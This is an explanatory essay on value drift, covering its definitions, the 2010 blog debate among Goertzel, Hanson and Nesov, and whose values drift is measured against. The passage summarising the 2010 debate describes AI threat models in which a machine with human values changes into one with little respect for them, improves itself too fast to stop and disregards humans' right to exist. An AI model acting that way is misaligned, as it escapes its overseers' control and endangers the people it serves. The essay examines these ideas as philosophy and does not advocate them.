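# Value drift: what it is, and whether to judge it by its outcome or by how it happens

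## What does value drift mean?

Value drift occurs when the future comes to be optimised for something other than a given set of values. Philosophers, economists and artificial intelligence researchers use the term when they debate the very long run, and whether people alive now should mind if their descendants want different things. Some think that only the resulting world matters. Others think that it also matters how the values changed, or that it is a loss if existing values disappear, whatever replaces them.

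As a hypothetical example, a religious sect settles an empty valley to live in poverty and prayer. Each generation teaches its children the sect's rule but relaxes it a little, first to sell surplus grain, then to lend out the proceeds, then to shorten services on market days. After two hundred years the valley is a prosperous trading town with a warehouse where the chapel stood. Its people work hard at getting richer and are content. No one conquered them or lied to them. The founders would say that their descendants had abandoned the purpose of settling there, and measured against the founders' values, the community has drifted.

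### Values, beliefs and what "optimised" means

A practice can change without a change in values. A belief is a view about how the world is, while a value is a standard for ranking the ways the world could be. Suppose the founders forbade lending at interest because they thought it always ruined the borrower. Their descendants lift the ban after seeing loans pay for mills and barns. The descendants have learned a fact, and the founders might have lifted the ban had they learned it. A participant in the 2010 debate described below claimed that real ancestors who disapproved of interest would change their minds if they saw how well loans work in a modern economy. But if the founders thought lending at interest was wicked even when the borrower benefited, the success of loans is irrelevant to their objection, and the end of the ban reflects a changed value.

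Sometimes there is no clear line between values and beliefs. *Ethics is not geometry* gives the example of a moth that steers by holding a constant angle to the moon (biologists dispute whether moths do this). The moth's wiring could count as a belief about the moon, a preference about the moon or just a motor programme, and it is unclear whether a moth circling a lamp believes that the lamp is the moon. Similarly, a child who pulls a hand away from a stove may dislike burns and believe that hot things cause them, or may simply dislike touching hot things. So an observer cannot tell from a change in a society's behaviour alone whether its values changed.

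A terminal value is something valued for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something valued because it leads to something else. In a dialogue in Frank Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that human values really have changed, and he lists gender, family, work, religion, fashion and cosmology. Katja doubts that they have changed so much and brings up instrumental values. Her doubt has some force, because farmers may prize large families whose children work the fields, and their grandchildren in the city may prize small ones, while both want a secure household above all. But if the farmers wanted many children regardless of their use, the grandchildren differ from them in a terminal value. Strictly speaking, value drift is a change in terminal values. Finding better means to the same ends is not drift, and nearly everyone welcomes it.

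Another participant in the 2010 debate thought that so many people feel at ease about drift because they are probably not thinking about terminal values. On this view, they picture humanity getting clearer about what it ultimately wants, or better at working out how to get it, and they expect their own understanding to follow. A mind with entirely different ends is hard to imagine. When people hear about a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips, they tend to picture a clever eccentric who loves paperclips, or one who is mistaken about what is right. This explanation surely fits some people, but not Hanson, who expects future creatures to behave in ways that people now would dislike and accepts the prospect anyway.

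In engineering and decision theory, to optimise is to pick the available option that ranks highest by some standard. A set of values, V, can be understood as a ranking of possible futures from worst to best. A future is optimised for V to the extent that whatever shapes it pushes towards futures that rank high in V. If the push follows a different ranking, W, the future is optimised for W, and how well it does by V depends on how similar the two rankings are for the futures within reach. In the valley, V is the founders' ranking, with devotion at the top, and W is their descendants', with prosperity at the top. Both groups think famine is bad, but they disagree about what to do with the chapel.

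Competition can push a society towards a state that none of its members intended or ranks highly, such as maximum output. This possibility separates value drift in the strict sense from two other things that are also called value drift.

### Three uses of the phrase

Within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, "value drift" usually refers to a change in a person, such as someone who gave away a tenth of their income at twenty-five but has lost interest by forty. Definitions in the movement range from any change in a person's values to a loss of motivation to act altruistically. One member distinguishes value drift, an internal change in what a person cares about or feels moved to do, from lifestyle drift, in which outside circumstances get in the way, as when a larger house or a more expensive wedding takes the money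 that would have gone to charity. On this account, either change counts as drift if it would prevent most of the good that the person could otherwise expect to do.

A critic inside the movement complained that members speak of drift only when people become less altruistic, never when they become more so. Another member pointed out that everyone who joins has drifted away from some earlier set of values. The critic added that much of what members measure is departure from a community, which need not involve any change of values. For example, a donor may stop giving because they took a pay cut to do charitable work directly. Defenders of the usage answered that the discussion concerns people who are already committed, so they naturally worry about loss of commitment. They also denied that the usage tracks only the amount of altruism, since a member who left a high-impact career to work in a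 homeless shelter would usually count as having drifted. The defenders explain the usage but concede the critic's main point, because on their account "drift" means movement away from one favoured set of values. The word also suggests a change outside anyone's control, and the critic worried that people who hear it applied to every revision of their views would become less willing to revise them.

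In its second use, "value drift" means a change over time in what most members of a society care about. The changes Hanson lists in the dialogue with Katja are of this kind, and he attributes them to cultural evolution, in which successful cultures persist, grow and are imitated.

In the third use, the one at issue from here on, the phrase refers to what the future is optimised for. It is easy to slide from one use to another, since a person's change of heart can feed into a society's and a society's into the future's. But each can happen alone:

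- **A person's commitments fade.** One donor in a city of several million loses interest in charity. The city's values are what they were, and so, near enough, is its future.
- **A society's values change.** The founders of the valley leave all the land to a trust, with a deed that reserves its income for worship. Their descendants stop caring about worship, but the trustees bring in monks from elsewhere and the prayers go on. The inhabitants have new values and the valley still serves the old ones.
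- **The future comes to serve other values.** Every household in the valley still ranks prayer above wealth. Any household that keeps the full hours of prayer, however, loses its farm to a neighbour who works through them, and so in the end they all work through them. Nobody has had a change of heart, and the valley is now optimised for output.

### The exchange of 2010

The argument over whether drift is acceptable took its present form in a series of blog posts in autumn 2010, prompted by a dispute about artificial intelligence. The Singularity Institute for AI, a research organisation, warned that advanced machines would probably be disastrous unless their builders took extraordinary care. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and adviser to the Institute, wrote about his own AI project and drew hostile comments from people influenced by the Institute. Several readers then asked for his view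 of the Institute's position, and on 29 October he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

*Goertzel on Friendly AI*, Hanson's reply, quotes Goertzel's main points. The "Scary Idea" is that work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with broad abilities like a person's) will very probably end the human race unless it starts from a design proved safe. Goertzel listed four reasons people give for this. First, a mind chosen at random from all possible minds would be unlikely to be friendly to humans. Second, a machine with roughly human values would soon change into one with little respect for those values. Third, a machine that reached a certain level would probably improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it, which the participants call a hard takeoff. Fourth, a hard takeoff from anything other than a provably friendly design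 would probably produce a system that did not respect humans' right to exist. Goertzel found the first reason reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the others.

He doubted the second because he questioned whether human value is as fragile as Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known writer, had argued. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* claims that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. Goertzel wrote that human value has evolved throughout history, already takes several forms, and will probably go on evolving together with AGI and other technology. History supports his claim that values change, but it is weaker evidence that the change is harmless, because people who judge past changes by the values those changes produced will naturally find that things turned out well.

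Hanson reached a similar conclusion from gloomier premises. He doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month, and he thought its creators had only a remote chance of constraining such a machine with a provably friendly design. But he expected the world economy to speed up greatly and suddenly, with most future intelligence residing in machines. He also thought uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce creatures with values unlike ours, who would do things we dislike. In that sense, he called a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI likely. He saw little point in trying to prevent it any time soon. He thought it was "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to deviate from ours, as ours have from our ancestors', and that attempting a world government to stop this would be riskier.

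In that reply, Hanson judged the drifted future acceptable, though not ideal. He also made a separate judgement about policy, that the remedy would be worse. He kept to this second judgement in later years but didn't treat it as beyond question. In a comment on the paper *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson (2012) wrote that people are right to be wary of the global control needed to stop any team from creating descendants who lack officially approved values. But he admitted that such control, which he called "value totalitarianism", was among the responses worth considering.

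Vladimir Nesov answered Goertzel and Hanson in a short post called "Value Deathism". The title refers to how people think about death. They strongly believe that death is almost impossible to avoid, and they find it undesirable, so they relieve the tension by persuading themselves that it is an illusion, as in belief in an afterlife, or that it is good. But whether death is avoidable and whether it is bad are separate questions. Nesov thought Goertzel and Hanson made the same mistake about values when they concluded that further change is all right because values have always changed.

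Nesov argued that if future agents have other values, none of the future will be optimised for ours, and it will be nowhere near as good as it could have been. He judged value drift by its end result, so he saw the same risk in sudden and gradual change, even though people treat a sudden change as morally important and a gradual one as "business as usual". He granted that preventing the loss might be impossible, but insisted that it would still be a loss.

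The charge has some force against Goertzel, since pointing to past changes in values does little to show that the next change will be good. It has less force against Hanson, who had already conceded that drift is not ideal. He argued for leaving it alone because of the drawbacks of preventing it, which are a legitimate consideration even for someone who recognizes the full loss from drift. The remaining disagreement between Hanson and Nesov is mostly about how large that loss is. Hanson's "not ideal" suggests a modest loss, while Nesov thought it was enormous.

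Readers of the post raised other objections. One denied that the future is ours to lose, because more and more other agents will share it and our claim on it weakens as they arrive. This reader compared humanity's values to its musical tastes, a collage of divergent things whose contributors keep changing, and wanted those values to keep changing too. The reply was that expecting a change does not make it desirable, and that making values change for the better is very difficult. Another reader accepted that drift is bad "literally speaking" but pointed out that their own values include a wish to learn. They would expect to revise their views after seeing what the future is like, and if they could not be there, they would want someone who had seen it and reflected to make the decisions.

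A later comment defending the argument restated the definition more exactly. It said the problem is that the future is optimised for something other than our values, however that comes about, rather than that we "lose our values". "Our values" here refers to a fixed idea, which doesn't depend on what happens later or on whether anyone in the future holds those values. By this definition, there is no drift in the valley with the trust in place, even though none of the inhabitants still hold the founders' values. If every household is devout but works through the hours of prayer, the drift is complete despite universal support for those values.

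A respondent who had once resisted the argument thought this wording was too abstract to move anyone and suggested using a concrete catastrophe instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a future in which competition rewards nothing but endless, repetitive drudgery aimed at tiny improvements in some measure of economic output. The example is vivid, and it makes the conclusion easy to accept because such a world is bad by almost any human standard, whereas the contented trading town is harder to judge.

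The restatement defines value drift but leaves open whether drift in that sense is the right thing to worry about. The fixed reference values have to be somebody's, and they could be what people want today or what they would want after learning more and thinking well. The objection about learning depends on which is chosen. Calling the drifted future bad also requires comparing it with an alternative, and it will look much worse against the best future imaginable than against any future people could realistically bring about. Nesov's side also asserted, more than argued, that the process doesn't matter. Someone could accept the rest of the definition and still think that it matters whether the valley's children were persuaded or manipulated, or that something of worth disappeared with the last person who wanted to pray.

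## Against whose values is drift measured?

Four kinds of reference values come up in arguments about drift: one person's present values, the values that person would hold on reflection, the values all human cultures share, and moral truth, meaning facts about right and wrong that hold whatever anyone thinks. Whether a change counts as drift can depend on which of these is used. Suppose one of the valley's founders condemns lending at interest. He learned the rule as a boy and has never questioned it, but he would drop it if he saw how credit works. He dies without seeing this, and a century later his descendants lend at interest every day.

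| Reference values | Is the lending drift? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The founder's present values | Yes | He condemns lending at interest, and the town runs on it |
| His values on reflection | No | He would accept it once he understood credit |
| Values common to all cultures | No | Cultures have disagreed about interest, so no shared value forbids it |
| Moral truth | Only if lending at interest really is wrong | His opinion, before or after learning, does not make it right or wrong |

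The founder's present values are easy to find out by asking him, but they include his mistakes. If a trust enforced the ban forever, the future would match his present values on this point, even though he would have lifted the ban himself after a month in a town with a working bank. The valley that keeps the ban is the one that has gone wrong when measured against his values on reflection, so a society can fail its founders by not changing. Counting only his terminal values does not help much, because he has never worked out whether his objection to interest is terminal or instrumental.

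A participant in the 2010 debate thought the two sides meant different things by "our values". The phrase could mean the values of modern, educated Westerners, as opposed to those of the ancient Greeks or medieval Islam. It could also mean a core that all civilisations so far have shared, such as the view that you shouldn't stab someone who has just saved your life. On this reading, Goertzel and Hanson are relaxed because they are thinking of modern Western values, which are recent anyway, while Yudkowsky is alarmed because he is thinking of the core. That probably explains part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because some of the behaviour Hanson expects from future creatures could well violate the core.

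The shared core is a weak standard because it contains so little. People in the future could keep all of it and still drop everything else that any particular culture cared about, including the founders' prayers. The core also depends on which cultures have existed. If every society up to some date had accepted slavery, abolition would have counted as drift.

People who believe in moral truth can, in principle, measure drift against that truth instead of anyone's opinions. One defender compares it with history, where historians can try to get the facts about the past right, though those facts can't make anyone try. Historians' claims are opinions too, and the past still makes them right or wrong, which answers the common objection that anyone who claims to have found the moral truth is only reporting an opinion. But there is no agreed way to check whether a moral claim is true. By this standard,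 a move away from present human values could be an improvement, though whether past changes were improvements is a separate question.

### A standard that stays put

Whichever values we measure drift against have to stay fixed while the future changes. Suppose "our values" meant whatever values people hold at the time. The standard would be devotion while the founders are in charge and prosperity once their descendants take over. The trading town would then do well by the standard of its day, and so would any society whose members get what they want, including one that has come to prize cruelty. No change in people's values could count as drift, and the only drift left would be the kind that competition forces on people against their wishes.

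One participant in a 2010 discussion tried to define a preference that would change as people's values changed. This person valued a future that its own inhabitants like, provided their likes developed from ours through "honest value drift". Another participant replied that if you value whatever future people value, you and they have the same values by stipulation, and nothing has drifted. If their values do differ from yours, you will eventually dislike things they like, and by claiming to care only about their being pleased, you leave out most of what you care about. Someone else pointed out that an empty world meets the condition trivially.

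The reply is too quick. A father can want his daughter to have the music she likes while hating it himself. They don't share a taste. He has a fixed value, that she should have what she likes, and different music satisfies it as her taste changes. In the same way, fixed reference values can include a wish for later people to live as they choose. Nesov's side allowed for something similar. They said that a single authority in control of the world could keep the future optimised while letting people with different or changing preferences live in it, if that was preferable, and that this would not be drift. What survives of their reply is the point that few people care only about whether future people are satisfied. The founders certainly didn't. (Whether they may impose their standard on later generations, which worried C. S. Lewis, is another matter.)

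A fixed standard also helps with a dispute about whether drift is bad "by definition". One critic objected that nothing that happens in the world can be bad by definition. The reply was that a misoptimised future must be worse than an optimised one, just as a bucket holding twenty apples of at least 100 grams each must weigh at least two kilograms. This is correct once we fix a ranking of possible futures, V, because a future optimised for a different ranking, W, can't be better by V than the future V ranks highest. But another critic noticed that "optimised" means nothing until someone specifies a ranking, and the future that is misoptimised by V may be the best one by W. The argument works equally well for any V, including the goal of a machine that only maximises paperclips, so it can't help anyone choose among the four standards.

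### The program and its output

Another commenter observed that people always rate their own values above those of their ancestors and descendants, simply because they judge by their own values. The commenter thought it was a mistake to conclude that people should never change their values. People do change them after hearing a good argument, and are often glad they did. So participants looked for something that could stay fixed while a person's opinions changed.

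One account defines drift as a change in a person's "moral frame of reference", which covers everything their morality could become through arguments they would accept. The frame can change even if the person's current opinions stay the same. No argument would persuade a consistent paperclip machine to make staples instead. Arguments could lead humans to many different moralities, though very probably not to one devoted to paperclips.

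One participant compared the frame to a complicated program. The program and its output are fixed, but nobody has seen all of the output. A person's current values are what they know of it so far. Suppose the program calculates the digits of pi. A clerk who has worked out the first forty guesses that the next is a seven, then does the calculation and finds that it isn't. This changes the clerk's opinion but not pi. The founder's view of interest resembles the clerk's guess. Now suppose someone secretly swaps the program for one that calculates a different number. The clerk's forty digits might be right for both numbers, but there is no reason to expect the rest to match.

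In another discussion, someone put the same distinction in terms of a mapping from beliefs to values. Write b for a person's beliefs about matters of fact and logic, and f for the rule that takes those beliefs to attitudes, so that the person's attitudes are f(b). For the founder,

f(loans ruin borrowers) = condemn lending, and
f(loans enrich borrowers) = permit lending.

In these terms, learning changes b and drift changes f. Beliefs about logic belong in b because people often fail to see what follows from things they already know.

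Both versions assume that a person has a definite f. That is reasonable for a machine whose goal is written in a file that anyone can open. A human being has habits, feelings and half-formed principles, which may not add up to a rule with one answer for every set of beliefs. Someone in the 2010 thread asked whether the values people discover in this way could diverge. The reply was that the frame determines the direction of the search, though nobody can know that direction explicitly. This doesn't settle whether the values could diverge.

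### What philosophers have meant by values on reflection

Philosophers had worked on a similar idea for much longer, partly to explain how something can be good for a person who doesn't want it. John Stuart Mill compared pleasures by asking which one people prefer when they are fully acquainted with both. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) surveys and defends modern "full information" accounts, in which what is good for a person is what they would prefer if they knew everything relevant about the options. Peter Railton, whom Sobel lists among the supporters of such accounts, asks what the informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. This avoids some implausible results. A founder who knew everything would have no use for a book about banking, but he would want his actual, uninformed self to read one.

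*Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), connected the idea with a puzzle about motivation. Michael Smith began from three claims that each look plausible: moral judgements express beliefs, anyone who makes one necessarily has some motive to act on it, and motives consist partly of desires. The claims seem inconsistent because beliefs and desires are usually thought to be separate states, so it is strange that a moral belief should always come with a desire. It is less strange if a moral judgement is a belief about what one would want under ideal conditions. David Lewis's contribution, reissued under the same title as Lewis (2009), defines our values, roughly, as whatever ideal conditions would dispose us to value. He then asks, among other things, what conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

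Some philosophers reject the approach. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, criticises Smith's view that moral reasons are those that would motivate ideal agents. Supporters of such views often compare values with colours, which normal observers see in good light. Jaffro thinks the comparison fails because a responsible agent appreciates values rather than responding to them as an eye does to a coloured surface.

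Yudkowsky proposed a version for machines, called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that converge.

These accounts are attractive for measuring drift because they tie the standard to what a person is like now and still leave room for learning. Whether they succeed depends on how well they handle several difficulties.

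### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should appeal to ideal conditions. Sobel reports that Enoch draws a comparison with a watch. People put a fresh battery in a watch because the time is independent of the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and a new battery would be pointless. Similarly, if the founder's desires determine what is good, it is unclear why his informed desires should do so any more than his ignorant ones. Enoch concludes that philosophers who hold this view must either rely on actual desires and accept hopeless verdicts, or idealise and, it seems, assume an independent truth about value for the idealised desires to track.

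Sobel replies with the example of an ice-cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a careful tester has them cleanse their palate between samples, keeps them equally hungry for each one and varies the order. The tester doesn't need to know the answer, or to believe that one flavour is best regardless of what anyone likes. The precautions make sure the taster is reacting to the ice cream, not to the lingering taste of toothpaste. Sobel thinks information does the same for desires, because it lets people react to what an option would really be like.

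This is a good answer in the founder's case, because he was condemning lending as he imagined it. It is weaker for more ambitious kinds of idealisation. Becoming calmer, more empathetic or more the person one wishes to be can change what someone wants without correcting any error about the options. Sobel also argues only about what is good for a person, though he thinks the argument extends to reasons for action. Drift concerns whole futures, which nobody can sample the way they can sample a flavour.

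### One endpoint or several

Even well-informed reflection might lead to different conclusions depending on the order in which someone learns things. The founder might first meet a miller who grew rich on a loan, and read about evictions only after making up his mind. Or he might meet an evicted family first. He would end up with the same information either way, but perhaps a different opinion. In terms of the mapping, f would then map the same b to several results.

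Full information might also turn him into someone he couldn't recognise. One philosopher imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light about, but it can't explain why in terms he would understand. It warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a dreadful mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone wrong. Another philosopher describes a woman who cares about her health, her friends and, most strongly, the environment. Her idealised selves might include a conservationist on a remote island and a terrorist who blows up power stations, and each would find the other's life repugnant.

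The optimistic reply is that most routes may lead to the same values, or at least to values that agree about a good deal. The woman's idealised selves, for example, would probably all reject some of the same lives. Partial agreement is enough to make sense of many claims about drift. A future has drifted if it is bad by every set of values that the founders could have reached through good reflection, and it hasn't if it is good by all of them. Where those sets of values disagree, as they might over whether a pious community may grow rich, there may be no fact of the matter. This line is less sharp than the one Nesov's argument suggests, but it can still be useful.

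Lewis's question about who "we" are raises the same problem between people. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, discusses what to say if some of us would respond favourably to a thing and others would not. One option is to treat value, and therefore drift, as relative to a person or group. Two founders who agree about everything today could have different values on reflection, and the town could drift from one founder's values while fulfilling the other's. An AI following Yudkowsky's proposal would act on whatever converges, so it would have little to act on if little converged.

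### Who decides what good reflection is?

The founder thinks good reflection means fasting and reading scripture, while his descendants think it means studying the accounts of a hundred borrowers. The two methods could easily lead to different views on charging interest, so someone has to choose between them. Full information is the most promising neutral method, but information alone doesn't determine how to weigh a principle against a strong feeling that contradicts it, or how much to favour a simple theory over a complicated one.

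If values on reflection are defined by the standards a person now accepts, the founder's own standards determine the result. This keeps the result connected to him, but it also protects his views about method from criticism. If he happily trusts a hypnotist, the hypnotist's suggestions become his values on reflection. It is also unclear why his views about method should overrule everything else he cares about. If his favoured method led him to stop loving his children, he could reasonably take that as a reason to drop the method.

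Having an improved version of the founder choose the method brings back the original problem, because someone has to decide which changes are improvements. His approval of the method afterwards isn't enough either, because effective brainwashing can also make people approve of what was done to them.

The philosopher who imagined a galaxy-sized double of himself concludes that imagined selves are advisers, and that people have to choose which of them to listen to. If he is right, people partly create their values as they reflect, and the comparison with a fixed program is only partly correct. The founder's reference values would be settled where all his plausible ways of reflecting agree, and would stay open elsewhere until he chose. Deferring to a procedure carries little risk for someone with few firm convictions, but someone who is already sure of what matters could lose a great deal by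 it.

### Can people think themselves fundamentally mistaken?

The founder can easily admit that he might be wrong about interest, but it is harder to see how he could admit that the values he would hold on reflection might be wrong. Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for quasi-realism, Simon Blackburn's view that moral claims express attitudes but can still properly be called true or false. Blackburn has to explain moral doubt without appealing to an independent moral reality that people could be mistaken about. He suggests that people who think they might be wrong are worried that some improvement in their outlook, such as better information, would lead them to abandon their view.

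Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, grants that Blackburn's explanation covers many worries about error but argues that it fails for fundamental error, where a person holds a mistaken view that no improvement would change. On Blackburn's account, if my view is that stable, I have nothing left to worry about. But I can see that somebody else's view is equally stable and still think it wrong. Egan concludes that a quasi-realist must believe "I can't be fundamentally wrong about morality, though others can." Michael Ridge, in *I Might be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015), points out that Egan treats Blackburn's explanation as the only one available to quasi-realists. Ridge thinks they still need a fully general account of what it is to judge oneself fallible, but Egan's objection loses its force if they can supply one.

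Measuring drift against one's own values on reflection produces the same asymmetry. Suppose the founder's descendants reflect as well as he would have, but reach different values. He has to count the difference as a loss, because he has no further standard by which the values he would have reached could be wrong. For the same reason, they have to count a return to his values as a loss. Someone who measures drift against moral truth can say that the descendants may have discovered something the founder never would have. For anyone who believes in moral truth, this is an advantage of using it as the standard.

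### A change the victim can't notice

If drift is a change in the program, it can happen before any opinion changes. One participant in the 2010 debate found this unsettling and imagined aliens altering people so that their present values stay the same but their future moral learning takes a different course. The victims would never know. The participant also wondered on what grounds anyone could refuse such a change if the aliens offered it without saying what it was.

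In symbols, the aliens replace f with a new rule, g. The rules match for the beliefs the founder has now, so g(b) = f(b), but g gives a different result for some beliefs he will acquire later. Before the change, learning how credit works would have led him to permit lending. Now it would lead him to think that creditors may enslave anyone who defaults. Until he learns how credit works, he still condemns interest, and he would find nothing wrong if he searched his conscience, because his current values are the same under both rules.

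The aliens can't hide every change they might make. If the founder has already decided to permit lending if it proves harmless, that conditional judgement is one of his present values, and they can't remove it without changing those values. They can safely tamper only with matters on which he has no view yet. In principle, an observer could also catch them by keeping an unaltered copy of the founder, teaching both men the same things and comparing the results.

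The founder has lost nothing by the standard of his present values. By the standard of his values on reflection, the future starts to drift as soon as the altered founder, or people like him, begin to shape it. If the standard is moral truth, whether he has lost anything depends on where each path leads, and the tampering might even bring him closer to the truth. The choice of standard affects whether he should refuse the aliens' offer. He has good grounds to refuse, even without knowing the details, if he trusts his own way of learning more than an unexplained change. If he believed in moral truth and suspected that his own reflection was leading him away from it, he would have less to lose by accepting, though an arbitrary change would still be unlikely to correct the error.

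Some changes in how people reflect are harmless. Another participant compared them to the change in physics when Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's and left most predictions as they were. If the founder's own standards lead him to a better way of weighing arguments, the program includes instructions for revising itself, and he isn't drifting when he follows them.

The same thing could happen without aliens. Suppose the valley's schoolmaster keeps the founders' catechism word for word but begins to punish pupils who ask questions. The children recite what their parents recited, so a visitor who asked what they valued would hear no difference. The visitor would notice a difference only when news arrived of a working bank in the next valley and the children refused to go and look.

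## What makes a drifted future bad, and compared with what?

People who agree on whose values to use, and on every detail of life in the trading town, can still disagree about how badly the valley turned out, because they compare the town with different alternatives. One person compares it with the devout community that the founders planned. Another compares it with the hungry, quarrelling village that would probably have stood there if the founders' values had survived. A third compares it with an empty valley.

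In the 2010 debate, Nesov's side claimed that drift is bad "pretty much by definition", but even that argument depends on one of these comparisons.

### The argument by definition

The original argument was a short chain: drift leads to a future that isn't optimised, that future is worse than an optimised one, and so drift is bad. A few symbols make it easier to see which links hold. Let V₀ be the reference values and V₁ the later values, each written as a rule that gives every possible future a score. Call a future feasible if people could bring it about by some course of action. Among the feasible futures, let x₀ be the one that scores highest on V₀ and x₁ the one that scores highest on V₁. No feasible future has a higher V₀ score than x₀, and x₁ is a feasible future. Therefore

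V₀(x₀) − V₀(x₁) ≥ 0.

Whatever V₀ and V₁ contain, drift can't bring any gain by the reference values if the alternative is the best feasible future. It may not bring a loss either. Suppose the founders rank a praying valley first, a farming valley second and a trading valley third, and their descendants swap the last two. The values have changed, but both generations would choose the praying valley, so the drift causes no loss.

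Nesov needed a stronger conclusion than the formula supports, because he thought a drifted future would be nowhere near as good as it could have been. The formula is compatible with a loss of anything from a thousandth of a point to nearly everything. Only a separate argument, about the fragility of value, could show that the loss is large.

The formula also compares two agents who never make mistakes, but real people do. The founders might build their chapel on a flood plain. Descendants who care slightly less about prayer but understand rivers would build it on the hill, which is better by the founders' own values. *A model of value drift* examines this trade-off for decisions that one generation can either make or leave to a later one, which will know more but may care about other things. In a simulation, the probability of an outcome fell roughly exponentially with how far into the future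 the decision was delegated. The author says the results rely on restrictive assumptions, so the shape of the curve may not mean much. But the trade-off is real, and someone who holds V₀ could sensibly leave some decisions to people whose values have drifted a little.

The formula also doesn't give V₀ any authority over V₁. The descendants can swap the labels and prove that V₁(x₁) − V₁(x₀) ≥ 0, so by their values a return to the founders' plan can't be a gain. One participant described drift as bad from the original viewpoint, better from the new one and optimal from neither. That fits the valley, where the founders spent years building a chapel that their descendants had to clear for a warehouse. Another reader feared that life in the universe would be doomed if all intelligent beings attached as much importance to their own values as Nesov did. But the formula doesn't give anyone a reason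 to fight, because x₀ and x₁ aren't the only options. A town that keeps its warehouse and supports a dozen monks might satisfy both generations fairly well.

Naming the values also answers the critics who complained that "optimised" means nothing by itself. "Optimised for V₀" has a definite meaning, and the conclusion becomes that the drifted future is "worse by V₀". This conclusion is no weaker for the founders, who use V₀ to judge whether anything is worse, but someone who doesn't share V₀ learns from it only what the founders would think.

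### An example with numbers

The scores below are invented for illustration. They show how the founders' values might rate four futures for the valley.

| Future | Score on V₀ | How the drifted future compares |
|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 100 | 60 points worse |
| Likely future without drift | 55 | 15 points worse |
| Drifted future | 40 | (the future in question) |
| Extinction | 0 | 40 points better |

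All three comparisons are correct, but they have different uses. The gap of 60 measures how far the drifted future falls short of what people could have achieved. The gap of 15 estimates how much worse the drift made things, since it compares the town with what would probably have happened without the drift. The comparison with extinction is relevant to whether the valley's survival was worthwhile.

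Now suppose that the likely future without drift scores 30 instead of 55, perhaps because devout villages in that region usually starve or split into feuding sects. The drifted future is then 10 points better than the likely alternative. Only the forecast has changed, while the town and the founders' values are the same. So anyone who says drift did harm in this sense needs evidence about what would have happened without it.

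That evidence is hard to get, partly because past generations had little control over their future. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that states would grow and slavery would spread. One writer concludes that no generation can choose the future while competition is strong or change is largely random. If that's right, a society could keep its values and still end up with a future that is bad by those values.

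The numbers also require more assumptions than the formula does. To show that x₁ can't beat x₀, we only need to rank futures from worst to best. To say that the drifted future is 15 points worse than another, we need units, and to say that it has 40 per cent of the value of the best one, we also need a zero. The table sets extinction at zero, so anyone who thinks some futures would be worse than extinction would need negative scores.

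The best feasible future may also be too unlikely to be a useful comparison. Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, addresses a similar worry in *Convergence and Compromise*. The essay starts from the claim that, without a serious, coordinated effort, only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value. That doesn't imply that great futures are very unlikely, because people might aim for them. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The best feasible future is therefore a more reasonable comparison if people are likely to aim for it than if competition leaves them no freedom to do so.

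### Which comparison the disputants make

Nesov compared the drifted future with the best that people could have achieved, so in the example he would count a loss of 60. Goertzel compared it with the ordinary course of history, in which values have always changed. In the passages that *Goertzel on Friendly AI* quotes, he also doubts that anyone can build a provably safe AGI and proposes studying the ethics of early systems by experiment. If he is right, some of the futures that Nesov hoped for aren't feasible, and the best feasible one scores less than 100.

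Hanson's case for leaving drift alone rests on a different comparison, between letting values drift and trying to stop them. We can extend the example to see what this position requires. Suppose the founders could set up a powerful government to preserve their values. With probability p it works and produces the likely future without drift, at 55. Otherwise it becomes a tyranny that scores 10. The expected score is

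55p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 45p,

which is higher than 40 only if p is greater than two thirds. If success would produce the best feasible future instead, p only has to exceed one third. And if success would produce a future that scores 30, the attempt isn't worth making even when it is certain to work. Hanson and Nesov could agree on every score in the table and still disagree about prevention, because they might estimate p differently.

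In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson doubts that AI is likely to destroy much more value than other future scenarios. He thinks people who study the future should spread their attention over many scenarios, roughly in proportion to how likely each one is, with some extra weight for extreme consequences. Comparing scenarios helps people decide what to work on, but it doesn't make the loss from any one of them smaller. If every likely future destroyed most of what we value, they would all be equally disappointing by Nesov's measure.

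### Worse, bad, and bad for someone

The original argument went from "worse than if it's optimised" to "bad", which is a different claim. A harvest of ninety sacks is worse than a harvest of a hundred, but few farmers would call it a bad harvest. A future is bad in itself if it would be better for nothing to exist than for it to happen, which means a score below zero in the table. A world of endless torture would be bad in this sense even if every alternative were worse. The trading town scores 40, so the founders can regret it without thinking it's bad in itself.

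A future can also be bad for someone, meaning that it makes that person's life go worse. It's hard to find such a person in the valley, because the townspeople are content and the founders are dead. One participant in the debate pointed out that people do care about events after their death, arguing that nobody with a year to live would accept $1,000 if it meant their family would be tortured a minute after they died. Another replied that they expected no experience after death, so they didn't take later events into account and saw future people as like fictional characters.

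Most people would refuse the money, which shows that what they value isn't limited to their own experiences. But the torture is also bad for the family, whatever the dead person wanted, so the example doesn't settle whether events after a person's death can harm that person. A cleaner test would be a case with no other victims, such as someone quietly selling the chapel the day after the last founder dies. It's debatable whether the sale harms the founder, but Nesov's argument doesn't depend on the answer. It is about how whole futures rank, and one future can rank below another without being worse for any particular person.

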